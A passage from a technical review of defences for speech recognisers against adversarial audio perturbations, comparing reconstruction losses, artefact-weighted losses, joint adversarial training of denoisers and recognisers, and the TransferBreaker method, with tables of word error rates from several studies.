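This argument explains why direction matters, but it cannot predict a WER. The factor of 126 assumes that the gradient has the same magnitude at every sample. If the loss were equally sensitive to 160 of the samples and insensitive to the rest, the factor would be only about 13. The approximation also fails for larger residuals, because the gradient changes as the audio changes. For example, the recogniser loss can't be negative, so the −8 in the table is impossible unless the loss on the clean recording was at least 8. Random noise can also increase the loss through curvature, even when its first-order effects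 cancel. A real defence's errors are not random, because they depend on the speech.

### Noise and attacks of similar size

Prescott and colleagues' comparison of random noise with computed perturbations also shows that a perturbation's direction matters. They scored the recordings with PESQ, a program that compares a recording with the clean original to predict how listeners would rate its speech quality. An exact copy scores 4.64. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the noisy recordings scored 2.97 and the attacked ones 2.85, but Whisper's WER was 5.51% on the noisy recordings and 76.78% on the attacked ones.

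The same limit does not quite mean the same size. Prescott and colleagues used uniform noise, which is on average half as large as its limit, while their PGD attack can push every sample all the way to it. At equal limits, the attack could therefore have up to twice the L1 loss and three times the squared error of the noise. Comparing different limits removes this objection. The L1 values below follow from the limits, and the other columns are Prescott and colleagues' results for Whisper without a defence:

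| Added signal | L1 distance from clean audio | PESQ | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | at most 0.001 | 4.12 | 38.46% |
| Noise, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | 0.0025 | 2.97 | 5.51% |
| Attack, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | at most 0.005 | 2.85 | 76.78% |
| Noise, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | 0.01 | 1.63 | 6.14% |

The loudest noise is at least ten times as far from the clean audio as the quietest attack, but it causes far fewer errors. If these four signals were the outputs of four defences, both the L1 loss and PESQ would rank the quiet attack first and the loud noise last. The same reversal occurs on a smaller scale with the recogniser wav2vec 2.0, whose WER is 5.23% for the loudest noise and 10.06% for the quietest attack. Word error rates include the effect of both gaps, but the attacks maximised the recogniser loss, so a higher loss is the obvious explanation for the extra errors.

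Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in speaker verification. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. For male speakers, an iterative attack raised it from 1.2% to 56.7%. Adding Gaussian noise to the attacked recordings increased the squared error from 22.7 to 138.9 but cut the equal error rate to 13.0%. Two denoisers trained on stored attacks had squared errors of 74.4 and 9.8 but similar equal error rates of 32.4% and 30.7%. None of these attacks targeted transcription, and Whisper's WER stayed below 5% for all these recordings.

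### Leftover noise and artefacts

Research on speech enhancement, the removal of ordinary background noise, has looked more closely at which errors hurt a recogniser. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, split the output of an enhancement network into three parts:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{noise}} + e_{\text{artefact}}$$

The first part is the scaled copy of the clean speech that best fits the output. The second is whatever else in the output can be written as a mixture of the clean speech and the original noise. The third is the remainder, which the network must have produced. In practice, the method also allows for slightly delayed copies of the speech and noise.

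Suppose a recording has only three samples. The clean speech is (1, 0, 0), the noise is (0, 1, 0), and the network returns (0.9, 0.2, 0.3). This output is the sum of a target part (0.9, 0, 0), a noise error (0, 0.2, 0) and an artefact (0, 0, 0.3). If the network had returned (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) instead, the output would have more noise error and less artefact, but the same squared error.

Iwamoto and colleagues then made each kind of error larger or smaller, put the parts back together and ran a recogniser on the result. Their 5,000 test recordings had noise as loud as the speech. Shrinking the artefacts reduced WER greatly, while shrinking the leftover noise made little difference. They suggest this is because the recogniser's training data included noise but not artefacts, which are too varied to anticipate. The experiment requires separate recordings of the clean speech and the noise, so it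 can be used to analyse errors but not as a defence.

### Losses that penalise artefacts

Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, turned this finding into a training loss. The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) compares the target part with the total error. Their loss is a negative SDR in which the artefacts count for more:

$$L_{\text{AB}} = -10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2}{\|e_{\text{noise}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{artefact}}\|_2^2}$$

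With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary SDR loss. Ochiai and colleagues tried values up to 3.5 and chose 1.5 for recordings with one speaker, so that the energy of the artefacts counts 2.25 times. They compared it with the ordinary SDR loss and with a squared error expressed in decibels. The network and the recogniser were the same each time. The artefact ratio in the table is the level of speech and leftover noise relative to the artefacts, so a higher value means fewer artefacts:

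| Training loss | SDR (dB) | Artefact ratio (dB) | PESQ | WER, simulated noise | WER, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 0.2 | – | 1.21 | 15.9% | 28.7% |
| Squared error in decibels | 10.5 | 11.6 | 2.00 | 16.6% | 31.7% |
| SDR | 12.0 | 14.0 | 2.33 | 14.8% | 30.8% |
| SDR with extra weight on artefacts | 11.3 | 16.7 | 1.94 | 13.0% | 22.3% |

Training with squared error improved the signal by about 10 dB but slightly raised the word error rate on both test sets. The artefact-weighted loss gave lower SDR and PESQ scores than the ordinary SDR loss, but the fewest word errors. The difference was largest on the 1,320 real recordings, which came from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions.

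Ochiai and colleagues also describe two ways a signal loss can fail. If the SDR loss allows for too many delayed copies of the speech, the network can learn to produce meaningless signals with a high SDR and a very high WER. If the loss directly rewards a high signal-to-artefact ratio, the best output is the unprocessed noisy recording, which contains no artefacts. In preliminary tests, adding such a term to the loss raised the average ratio without improving WER.

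These results came from an older type of recogniser, but the problem also occurs with a stronger one. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *How Does End-to-End Speech Recognition Training Impact Speech Enhancement Artifacts?*, used a Transformer recogniser that takes its input from WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder. The noise ratio below compares the target with the leftover noise. All ratios are for simulated recordings.

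| Front end | SDR (dB) | Noise ratio (dB) | Artefact ratio (dB) | WER, simulated | WER, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4.7 | – | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Trained on a signal loss | 9.0 | 21.5 | 9.4 | 12.3% | 9.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on the recogniser loss | 9.0 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 6.2% | 3.9% |

The enhancement network removed most of the noise but nearly doubled the word error rate (WER) on real recordings. Fine-tuning on the recogniser loss then halved the WER on simulated recordings, while the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) stayed at 9.0 dB. The total error in the enhanced signal was as large as before, but more of it was noise and less of it was artefacts.

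Ho, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NAaLoss*, object that the split into noise and artefacts is inaccurate when the noise resembles the speech, as with a babble of other voices. They define artefacts by what the enhancement network $h$ does to different inputs. Clean speech $x$ should come out unchanged, noise $n$ alone should come out as silence, and the output for the mixture minus the output for the noise should equal the clean speech. With $d$ for a distance such as L1, their loss is:

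$$L = 0.8\, d\big(h(x+n),\, x\big) + 0.1\,\Big[ d\big(h(x),\, x\big) + d\big(h(x+n) - h(n),\, x\big) \Big] + 0.1\, d\big(h(n),\, 0\big)$$

The first term is an ordinary reconstruction loss, the bracket penalises artefacts, and the last term penalises leftover noise. Ho and colleagues fine-tuned two existing enhancement networks with this loss and tested each with two recognisers, one trained on clean speech and one on noisy speech. WER fell in all four combinations. The largest drop was from 10.21% to 9.53%, and the smallest was from 7.21% to 7.03%. PESQ hardly changed. The simpler network did worse when trained from scratch with the same loss, giving a WER of 14.12% with the recogniser trained on clean speech. The test set had only 824 utterances from two speakers, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

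A simpler remedy, which needs no training, is to mix some of the noisy recording back into the enhanced one. This adds speech and noise but no artefacts. On Ochiai and colleagues' real recordings, it reduced the WER of the network trained on squared error from 31.7% to 22.5%, about the same as with the artefact-weighted loss. But in Ho and colleagues' test, it raised the WER of the recogniser trained on clean speech from 10.21% to 15.01%, because that recogniser could not handle the noise.

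All of these studies used ordinary noise, and their conclusions may not apply to attacks. A recogniser trained on noisy speech can tolerate leftover background noise because the noise has no particular relation to the recogniser's gradient, but a leftover perturbation is aligned with that gradient. A loss that reduces artefacts by leaving in more of the original disturbance could therefore do more harm than good under attack, and mixing half of the attacked recording back in would restore half of the perturbation. The finding about artefacts is more likely to apply, since a defence that processes every recording adds them whether or not there is an attack.

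### When signal quality and word error rate improve together

Better signals often lead to fewer word errors. In Ho and colleagues' baseline test, PESQ rose from 1.97 on noisy speech to 2.69 with the simpler network and 3.11 with the more advanced one. For the recogniser trained on clean speech, WER fell from 23.76% to 10.21% and 7.37% respectively. For the one trained on noisy speech, it fell from 8.32% to 7.21% and 6.62%. Prescott and colleagues saw a similar pattern among codecs under a non-adaptive attack, where Mimi had both the best speech quality and the lowest WER.

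To first order, the harm depends on both the size and the direction of the residual, so a defence with a lower reconstruction loss can still leave more word errors. If two defences make similar kinds of errors, the one that makes smaller errors will usually do less harm. The reconstruction loss is least reliable for comparing errors of different kinds, such as noise and artefacts, or random noise and a computed perturbation.

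The recogniser also matters. *Too Good to Be True* tested five enhancement networks on 30 noisy recordings and had 20 people transcribe them as well. All five networks raised the predicted speech quality. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus WER, with negative values set to zero:

| Recogniser | Noisy | Best network | Worst network | Networks that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet | 58.2 | 72.7 | 59.7 | 5 |
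| wav2vec 2.0 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 4 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 | 0 |
| Parakeet | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 0 |
| Human listeners | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 | 0 |

The two CTC recognisers at the top did poorly on noisy speech, so removing the noise usually helped. Whisper and Parakeet, a transducer from Nvidia, were trained on very large datasets that include noisy speech, and every enhancement network made them less accurate. People also recognised fewer words after enhancement. Of the five networks, the one with the best score on a second measure of speech quality gave the lowest word accuracy, both for people and for every recogniser.

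Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, report an even more one-sided result for four modern recognisers, including Whisper and Parakeet. MetricGAN+, a denoiser trained directly to improve perceptual scores such as PESQ, raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. With background noise 10 dB below the speech, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Error rates rose even on recordings without added noise. The study covers only one denoiser and 500 mock medical consultations, and it comes from a company that sells medical transcription and built one of the recognisers. Even so, it is a reason not to choose a defence for a modern recogniser by how clean the defence's output sounds.

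### From recogniser loss to word errors

Training on the recogniser loss deals with the first gap, since the gradient then includes the recogniser's sensitivity to each sample. The second gap remains. Suppose two versions of a defence process the same attacked recording, and the recogniser then assigns these probabilities to whole transcripts:

| | True transcript | Strongest rival | Recogniser loss | Result |
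|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.20 | Rival, with errors |
| Version B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.39 | True transcript |

Version A has the lower loss because the loss, $-\ln P(y \mid g(x'))$, depends only on the probability of the true transcript. The search, however, compares that probability with those of the rivals. In version B, the remaining 0.75 is spread over many rivals, each less probable than the true transcript. A training step could even lower the loss by turning version B into version A, if it moved probability from many weak rivals to both the true transcript and the strongest rival.

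The loss also doesn't depend on how many words are wrong in the model's output. If the true transcript is "This is the human ASR output", the model might output "This is the real ASR output", for a WER of 16.7%, or "Transfer is sand from my account", for a WER of 83.3%. If the true transcript has a probability of 0.30 in both cases, the loss is 1.20 in both.

A loss below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, guarantees a correct transcript if the search always finds the most probable one, because the true transcript then has a probability above 0.5 and no other can be more probable. With such a search, the share of recordings with at least one error therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. But this guarantee is of little use for long sentences. If a recogniser gives each of 20 correct words a probability of 0.95, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.03, although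 greedy search would get every word right.

Averaging the loss over recordings can also favour the defence that gets more transcripts wrong. Suppose that, with one defence, the recogniser gives the true transcript a probability of 0.9 on nine of ten attacked recordings, but has a loss of 12 on the tenth. The average loss is 1.29, and one transcript is wrong. With another defence, all ten recordings look like version A above, so the average loss is lower, at 1.20, but all ten transcripts are wrong. A single recording with a very high loss affects WER less than it affects the average loss, because a wrong transcript rarely counts for much more than 100%.

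A recogniser such as Whisper sometimes repeats the same words over and over. Cross-entropy does not count these extra words, because it is calculated along the true transcript, whose length is fixed. *Too Good to Be True* reports a word accuracy of −2061% (a WER of 2161%) for one Whisper transcript. A few such transcripts can dominate an average. The correlation between a small Whisper model and human listeners on individual recordings fell from 0.82 to 0.32 when negative accuracies were not set to zero.

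The second gap may be smaller in practice. When Iwamoto and colleagues fine-tuned their enhancement network on the recogniser loss, WER on real recordings fell from 9.4% to 3.9% with WavLM and from 27.1% to 15.1% with simpler input features. Before that, with the network trained on the signal loss, both systems had done worse than with no front end. This evidence is indirect, since the study used ordinary noise and did not compare recogniser losses with word errors for individual recordings.

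The same gap affects the attacker, who also optimises the recogniser loss instead of word errors. If versions A and B came from two perturbations rather than two defences, an attacker who maximised the loss would choose B, which causes no errors, over A, which causes some. The WER under such an attack can therefore understate the damage that another perturbation of the same size would do.

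## Training the defence through the recogniser

A reconstruction loss penalises an error in the same way whether or not the recogniser is sensitive to it. A developer can avoid this by placing the recogniser behind the defence during training and lowering the recogniser loss instead, as Iwamoto and colleagues did for ordinary background noise. Attacks add a complication, because an attacker can look for a new perturbation whenever the defence changes. Training therefore has to include an attacker who does the same:

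$$\min_{\phi,\,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the front end $g$ and $\theta$ for those of the recogniser $f$. The attacker solves the maximisation, and the developer solves the minimisation by updating $\theta$, $\phi$ or both. Without the front end, this is the ordinary adversarial training objective for a recogniser. The clean recording $x$ appears only as the starting point of the attack, so the objective does not require the front end's output to resemble it.

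### One training step

Neither the maximum nor the minimum has an exact solution, so the training program alternates between them:

1. It takes a recording $x$ with its transcript $y$ and picks a limit $\varepsilon$.
2. It attacks the whole chain with PGD. Each PGD step follows the gradient of the recogniser loss back through both networks to the waveform, while all weights stay fixed.
3. It keeps the last $\delta$, passes the attacked recording through the chain once more and computes the loss.
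4. It follows the gradient back to the weights that the developer has chosen to train and changes them slightly to lower the loss.

The gradient for the front end's weights is a product of two factors, added up over the samples of the output $\hat{x} = g_\phi(x+\delta)$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_t} \, \frac{\partial \hat{x}_t}{\partial \phi}$$

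The first factor has the same magnitude for every wrong sample under the L1 loss, but under the recogniser loss it is the recogniser's sensitivity to that sample. Suppose the output is 0.001 too high at two samples, and raising it further would increase the recogniser loss at a rate of 0.5 for the first sample and decrease it at a rate of 0.05 for the second. The L1 loss pushes both samples down equally. The recogniser loss pushes the first down ten times as hard as it pushes the second up, away from its clean value. The defence's output can therefore move away from the original recording wherever doing so lowers the recogniser loss.

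Developers vary the attacks so that the model does not adapt to one particular strength. Joshi and colleagues used seven PGD steps, each a fifth of the limit, and drew the limit at random between 0.0001 and 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, so more than four in ten attacks had a limit below 0.001. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) also uses a random attack strength. Its training attacks only some of the recordings, starts doing so after a number of ordinary epochs, and adds the loss on clean audio to the loss on attacked audio:

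$$L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The clean term protects benign WER, which the min-max objective does not include directly.

### Fine-tuning the recogniser, the front end or both

Joshi and colleagues compared the possible choices of weights on one recogniser. It is a hybrid system, in which a 12-layer Conformer network estimates probabilities for each frame and a separate search combines them into words. Its training loss, lattice-free maximum mutual information, compares the total score of all paths that match the true transcript with the total score of all paths:

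$$L_{\text{MMI}} = -\ln \frac{\sum_{q \in \text{paths}(y)} s(x, q)}{\sum_{q} s(x, q)}$$

Here $s(x,q)$ is the score of path $q$ for the audio $x$. Training can lower the loss only by raising the true transcript's share of the total score.

The front end was TasNet, a convolutional denoiser that works on the waveform. It turns overlapping windows of 16 samples into vectors of 128 numbers, multiplies these by a mask and converts the result back to audio. Joshi and colleagues first trained it on stored attacks with a spectral loss. Because they computed these attacks in advance, they could use up to 200 PGD steps per recording, which would have taken months if done during training. They then fine-tuned the denoiser and the recogniser together on newly computed attacks. In another version, they froze the recogniser and updated only the denoiser. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the recogniser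 without a denoiser.

All tests used adaptive, targeted attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. Every defended system also added a little Gaussian noise to its input, as in randomised smoothing. The table shows WER in per cent after 500 PGD steps:

| System | Benign | Ground-truth, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Target, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Ground-truth, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Target, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
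|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53 | 97.81 | 40.71 | 100.59 | 16.47 |
| Smoothing only | 4.78 | 101.41 | 16.37 | 101.22 | 17.19 |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.63 | 94.05 | 55.40 | 92.44 | 71.96 |
| Fine-tuned recogniser, no denoiser | 4.97 | 68.84 | 91.07 | 101.95 | 10.03 |
| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned together | 5.17 | 62.36 | 97.94 | 96.25 | 48.92 |
| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.70 | 25.40 | 100.05 | 82.84 | 93.23 |

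At the lower limit, the denoiser trained on stored attacks barely improved recognition of the speaker's words. Fine-tuning it through the frozen recogniser reduced ground-truth WER to 25.40%. Target WER was about 100%, so almost none of the attacker's chosen phrase was transcribed. At the higher limit, where the attack is plainly audible, the same system still blocked the phrase but got most of the speaker's words wrong. Fine-tuning only the recogniser made the attack more effective at this limit, lowering target WER below that of the undefended system.

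The fine-tuned denoiser was trained with a loss from the recogniser and on attacks newly computed against the current defence, whereas the stored-attack denoiser was trained with neither. Joshi and colleagues did not test a denoiser trained with the spectral loss on such attacks, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement is due to the recogniser loss.

The advantage of freezing the recogniser is also hard to explain. Training both networks could still leave the recogniser unchanged, so the lowest possible training loss cannot be higher than with a frozen recogniser. The difference must come from how training proceeded or how well the result carried over to new recordings and longer attacks. Joshi and colleagues froze the recogniser because they feared it would overfit to attacked audio and do worse on clean speech, but the frozen version had the highest benign WER of all.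 They also expected the small denoiser to need fewer epochs than the full chain, which could have helped if joint training stopped too early.

### Results with weaker attacks

With fewer attack steps, the ranking changes. The next table shows ground-truth WER from the same study, with smoothing again in all defended systems:

| System | FGSM, 0.001 | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | 7-step PGD, 0.001 | 7-step PGD, 0.01 | 7-step PGD, 0.1 |
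|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.22 | 11.56 | 74.84 | 25.89 | 63.63 | 95.71 |
| Smoothing only | 10.43 | 13.12 | 79.23 | 10.48 | 65.68 | 94.73 |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 5.95 | 21.65 | 81.72 | 5.90 | 40.61 | 92.64 |
| Fine-tuned recogniser, no denoiser | 5.70 | 20.48 | 82.30 | 5.90 | 40.42 | 93.71 |
| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned together | 5.70 | 6.00 | 21.40 | 5.22 | 12.19 | 78.99 |
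| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 6.24 | 9.65 | 90.05 | 6.39 | 10.29 | 65.29 |

The version with the frozen recogniser did worse than no defence under strong single-step (FGSM) attacks. At a limit of 0.1, its WER was 90.05%, compared with 74.84% for the undefended recogniser, and at 0.2 it was 100%, compared with 91.32%. Both limits are far above the maximum of 0.02 used in the training attacks. The jointly trained version had much lower WERs of 21.40% and 55.58%, although freezing the recogniser gave better results under 500-step PGD.

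On average over five limits, joint training lowered WER under FGSM by 19.3 percentage points. Under seven-step PGD, the frozen version lowered it by 22.3 points, from 57.9% to 35.6%. Joshi and colleagues call this change an increase in their abstract, but their results section and the individual error rates show a decrease. The abstract also gives an average reduction of 45.08 points for 500-step PGD, which combines a reduction of 72.4 points at a limit of 0.01 with one of only 17.8 points at 0.1.

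Some of the multi-step results probably overstate the protection. At a limit of 0.1, the frozen version had a WER of 65.29% after seven PGD steps and 82.84% after 500, but 90.05% after the single FGSM step. PGD can reach any perturbation that FGSM can, so it did not find the most damaging ones. The reason may be that all these attacks were designed to produce a target phrase, and errors in the speaker's words were a side effect. The training attacks were instead designed to raise the loss for the true transcript. Joshi and colleagues did not report a test with such an attack.

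Ordinary fine-tuning on damaged audio can provide much of the benefit of joint training. In *Adversarial Joint Training with Self-Attention Mechanism for Robust End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li et al. (2021) trained an enhancement network and a recogniser together on speech with background noise, using a discriminator as an additional training signal. On noise similar to the training noise, this cut a Conformer recogniser's error rate by 63.8% compared with training on clean speech. Compared with retraining the recogniser on noisy and enhanced speech, the improvement was only 2.5%, or 5.2% on unfamiliar noise. A fair test of joint training should therefore include a recogniser already trained on the front end's output.

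### Training against attacks from the public base model

Nafez and colleagues' TransferBreaker assumes a weaker attacker, who can compute gradients only on the public base model that an organisation fine-tuned to make its private one. More fine-tuning data does little to stop such attacks. Private models fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech still had a WER of about 82% under attack, only four to five points lower than those fine-tuned on 30 hours.

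TransferBreaker changes the recogniser's own weights and has no front end. Its simplest component computes the perturbation on the frozen base model and trains the private model to transcribe the result correctly. To first order, a max-norm attack on the private model and one on the base model add these amounts to the private model's loss $L_t$:

$$\text{attack on the private model: } \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L_t\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{attack on the base model: } \varepsilon\, \nabla_x L_t \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_b)$$

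where $L_b$ is the base model's loss. Standard adversarial fine-tuning reduces the private model's sensitivity to all samples, while training on base-model attacks reduces it only in the directions that such an attack uses. Nafez and colleagues argue that the broader goal constrains the model more than necessary.

An example with two samples shows what the narrower goal leaves out. Suppose the private model's gradient is (0.3, −0.4) and both components of the base model's gradient are positive. The attack on the base model raises both samples by $\varepsilon$, which does no harm because it changes the private model's loss by $(0.3 - 0.4)\,\varepsilon = -0.1\,\varepsilon$. An attacker with access to the private model would raise the first sample and lower the second, increasing the loss by $0.7\,\varepsilon$.

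TransferBreaker therefore also trains on perturbations that work on both models. Each of ten PGD steps combines the normalised gradients of the base model and the private model. The private model's share rises from 5% in the first step to 50% in the last. For each training example, the program tosses a coin to decide between a base-model perturbation and a mixed one. The full training loss is

$$L(f_t(x),\, y) + 4\, L(f_t(x+\delta),\, y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\, \big\| h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) \big\|_2^2$$

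Here $f_t$ is the private model, $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the outputs of the private and base encoders, and $d$ is the number of values in each output. $L$ is cross-entropy for Whisper and CTC for the other recognisers.

### Matching internal representations

The last term of TransferBreaker's loss penalises how far an attack moves the encoder's output. Nafez and colleagues added it because recordings with more character errors also tended to have a larger distance between their clean and attacked representations. Such a representation-matching loss lies between a reconstruction loss and a recogniser loss. Like a reconstruction loss, it needs no transcript, but it measures errors after the encoder has processed them. ROSETok's training compares its representations with Whisper's for a similar purpose.

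If training could freely change both the reference representation and the one compared with it, the encoder could reach a penalty of zero by giving the same output for every recording. Nafez and colleagues compare two ways to prevent this. One treats the private model's representation of the clean recording as a constant, and the other uses the frozen base model's representation. For Whisper-medium on attacked Polish recordings, WER was 28.4% without the penalty, 26.6% with the private model as the reference and 24.2% with the base model. For wav2vec 2.0, the corresponding WERs were 26.5%, 25.9% and 24.8%.

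Reducing movement in the representation does not reduce word errors proportionally. The penalty cut the estimated squared movement for wav2vec 2.0 on Polish from 5,041 to 529, but WER under attack fell by only 1.7 points. For Whisper-medium, the squared movement fell from 438,244 to 147,456 and WER fell by 4.2 points. The penalty weights all directions of movement equally, so it has the same weakness as a squared error on the waveform.

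### TransferBreaker's results

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four recognisers on about 30 hours of speech from Common Voice in each of three languages. Besides two Whisper models and wav2vec 2.0, they used MMS, a CTC recogniser that covers more than 1,000 languages. The training attacks could be almost twice as large as the test attacks, with a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB instead of 27 dB. The test attacks were untargeted, ran for 50 steps and came from the base model. The table shows WER in per cent, averaged over Polish, Portuguese and Arabic:

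| Recogniser | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | attacked | Adversarial fine-tuning, clean | attacked | TransferBreaker, clean | attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 15.6 | 93.4 | 19.0 | 48.4 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 15.7 | 83.4 | 17.5 | 43.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 18.3 | 100.4 | 24.0 | 41.4 | 22.4 | 31.4 |
| MMS | 15.9 | 93.1 | 20.5 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 26.4 |
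| All four | 16.4 | 92.6 | 20.3 | 42.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 |

TransferBreaker had lower error rates than standard adversarial fine-tuning, both under attack and on clean speech. Doubling the number of epochs of adversarial fine-tuning did not close the gap, and on Polish it reduced Whisper-medium's WER under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%. Other attacks from the base model, including PGD with 1,000 steps and methods designed to transfer well, raised TransferBreaker's WER by a few points at most.

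Front ends trained without the recogniser did worse in the same test. On attacked Polish recordings, a fine-tuned Whisper-medium had a WER of 86.7% without a defence, 64.2% behind the speech denoiser CleanUNet, 51.8% behind Kühne and colleagues' diffusion purifier and 24.2% behind TransferBreaker. The purifier also raised WER on clean recordings to 23.1%, compared with 12.0% for TransferBreaker. But the comparison favours TransferBreaker, because its training included attacks from the base model used in the test, while CleanUNet and the purifier were not trained on attacks.

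### Attackers who know the training method

To imitate an attacker who knows the training method, Nafez and colleagues applied TransferBreaker to the public base models with audiobook recordings and attacked the resulting copies. The table compares combinations of TransferBreaker's components on Whisper-medium in Polish (WER in per cent):

| Training | Clean | Attack from the base model | Attack from a copy |
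|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model attacks only | 11.0 | 22.4 | 57.6 |
| Base-model attacks and representation penalty | 10.8 | 19.5 | 56.6 |
| Base-model attacks and mixed attacks | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.8 |
| All three (TransferBreaker) | 12.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 |

The final design is a compromise between two assumptions about the attacker. Leaving out the mixed attacks works best against an attacker who has only the base model. Adding them makes the defence about five points worse against that attacker but more than twelve points better against the better-informed one.

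TransferBreaker offers less protection the more the attacker knows, as these error rates show:

| What the attacker has | Whisper-medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper-medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Training method and other data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Training method and the same data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
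| The private model itself | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

A stronger attack that combined six copies from different stages of training added another two to three points on Polish. If the attacker has the private model itself, TransferBreaker is no better than standard adversarial fine-tuning, and the two methods' error rates are within 0.6 points of each other in all four cases. Against attacks from copies, its average error rate is only slightly lower, at 43.1% compared with 45.0%. Nafez and colleagues do not report error bars, because repeating the training would have cost too much, so a difference of two points may not be reliable. TransferBreaker therefore helps mainly against attackers who use the base model and do not imitate the training.

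Nafez and colleagues note that guaranteeing the correct transcript would also rule out every target phrase, but a measured WER of 27.8% does not guarantee the correct transcript.

### Other versions of the recogniser loss

Developers can also change the loss to better match how the recogniser produces a transcript. Liao and colleagues compare four versions of adversarial training on Whisper-small, one of which uses ordinary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy assumes that the earlier tokens are correct. Decoding-trajectory training would address this problem because, as its name suggests, it follows the tokens that the recogniser produces during its search. Translation-invariant training appears to use attacks that still work when the input shifts slightly.

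Margin-weighted training gives more weight to examples where the right answer is only slightly more probable than the strongest alternative, or is less probable. The margin is the right answer's probability minus the alternative's. Of the two defence versions compared earlier, version A has the lower loss but a margin of −0.05, so its transcript is wrong, while version B has a margin of +0.05. Because the margin determines whether the transcript is right, weighting by it should direct training to the cases where a small change can remove an error.

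The changes made little difference. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, WER was between 5.70% and 5.86% for all four versions. Under PGD, it was 8.69% with cross-entropy, 8.13% with decoding trajectories, 9.61% with margin weights and 9.80% with translation invariance. Under FGSM with momentum, the four versions were within 0.8 points of each other. The differences were largest under an attack that also averages gradients over nearby inputs, where cross-entropy had the lowest WER (30.29%) and translation invariance the highest (39.14%). None of the four helped much against the attack through features and a vocoder. The test did not include adaptive attacks, which could change the ranking.

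*Hear No Evil* (2022) examines recognisers that have both a CTC output and a decoder that writes token by token, on top of a shared encoder. The training loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{CTC}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{CE}}$$

The recogniser can combine both outputs in the same way when it transcribes, or use the decoder alone. The study's training included no attacks, so it cost much less than adversarial training. The test used targeted PGD attacks on about 1,000 recordings from Common Voice, with a Euclidean-norm limit of 2.0. The attacker optimised whichever outputs the recogniser used. The table shows target WER, so higher values are better for the defender:

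| Outputs in training | Outputs when transcribing | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.53 | 15.19 | 7.14 |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.35 | 72.31 | 49.79 |
| Both, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Both | 61.55 | 37.49 | 20.40 |
| Both, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Decoder | 99.95 | 81.29 | 63.29 |

Joint training made the recogniser harder to attack only when it transcribed without the CTC output. When it used both outputs, the attacker could control the transcript through the weaker CTC part. *Hear No Evil* suggests that CTC is weaker because it tends to produce sharply peaked probabilities, which an attacker can exploit. Adding a third task, in which the encoder helped distinguish US from Indian accents, raised target WER after 2,000 steps by 17.25 points over the decoder-only model.

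These gains slow the attack more than they prevent it, since target WER fell steadily with more steps in every case. The results also do not measure how many of the speaker's words remained in the transcript. The gains still matter for a front end trained through such a recogniser, because if its training loss includes the CTC output but the deployed system uses only the decoder, part of the training protects an output that does not affect the transcript.

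### Computing cost and cheaper alternatives

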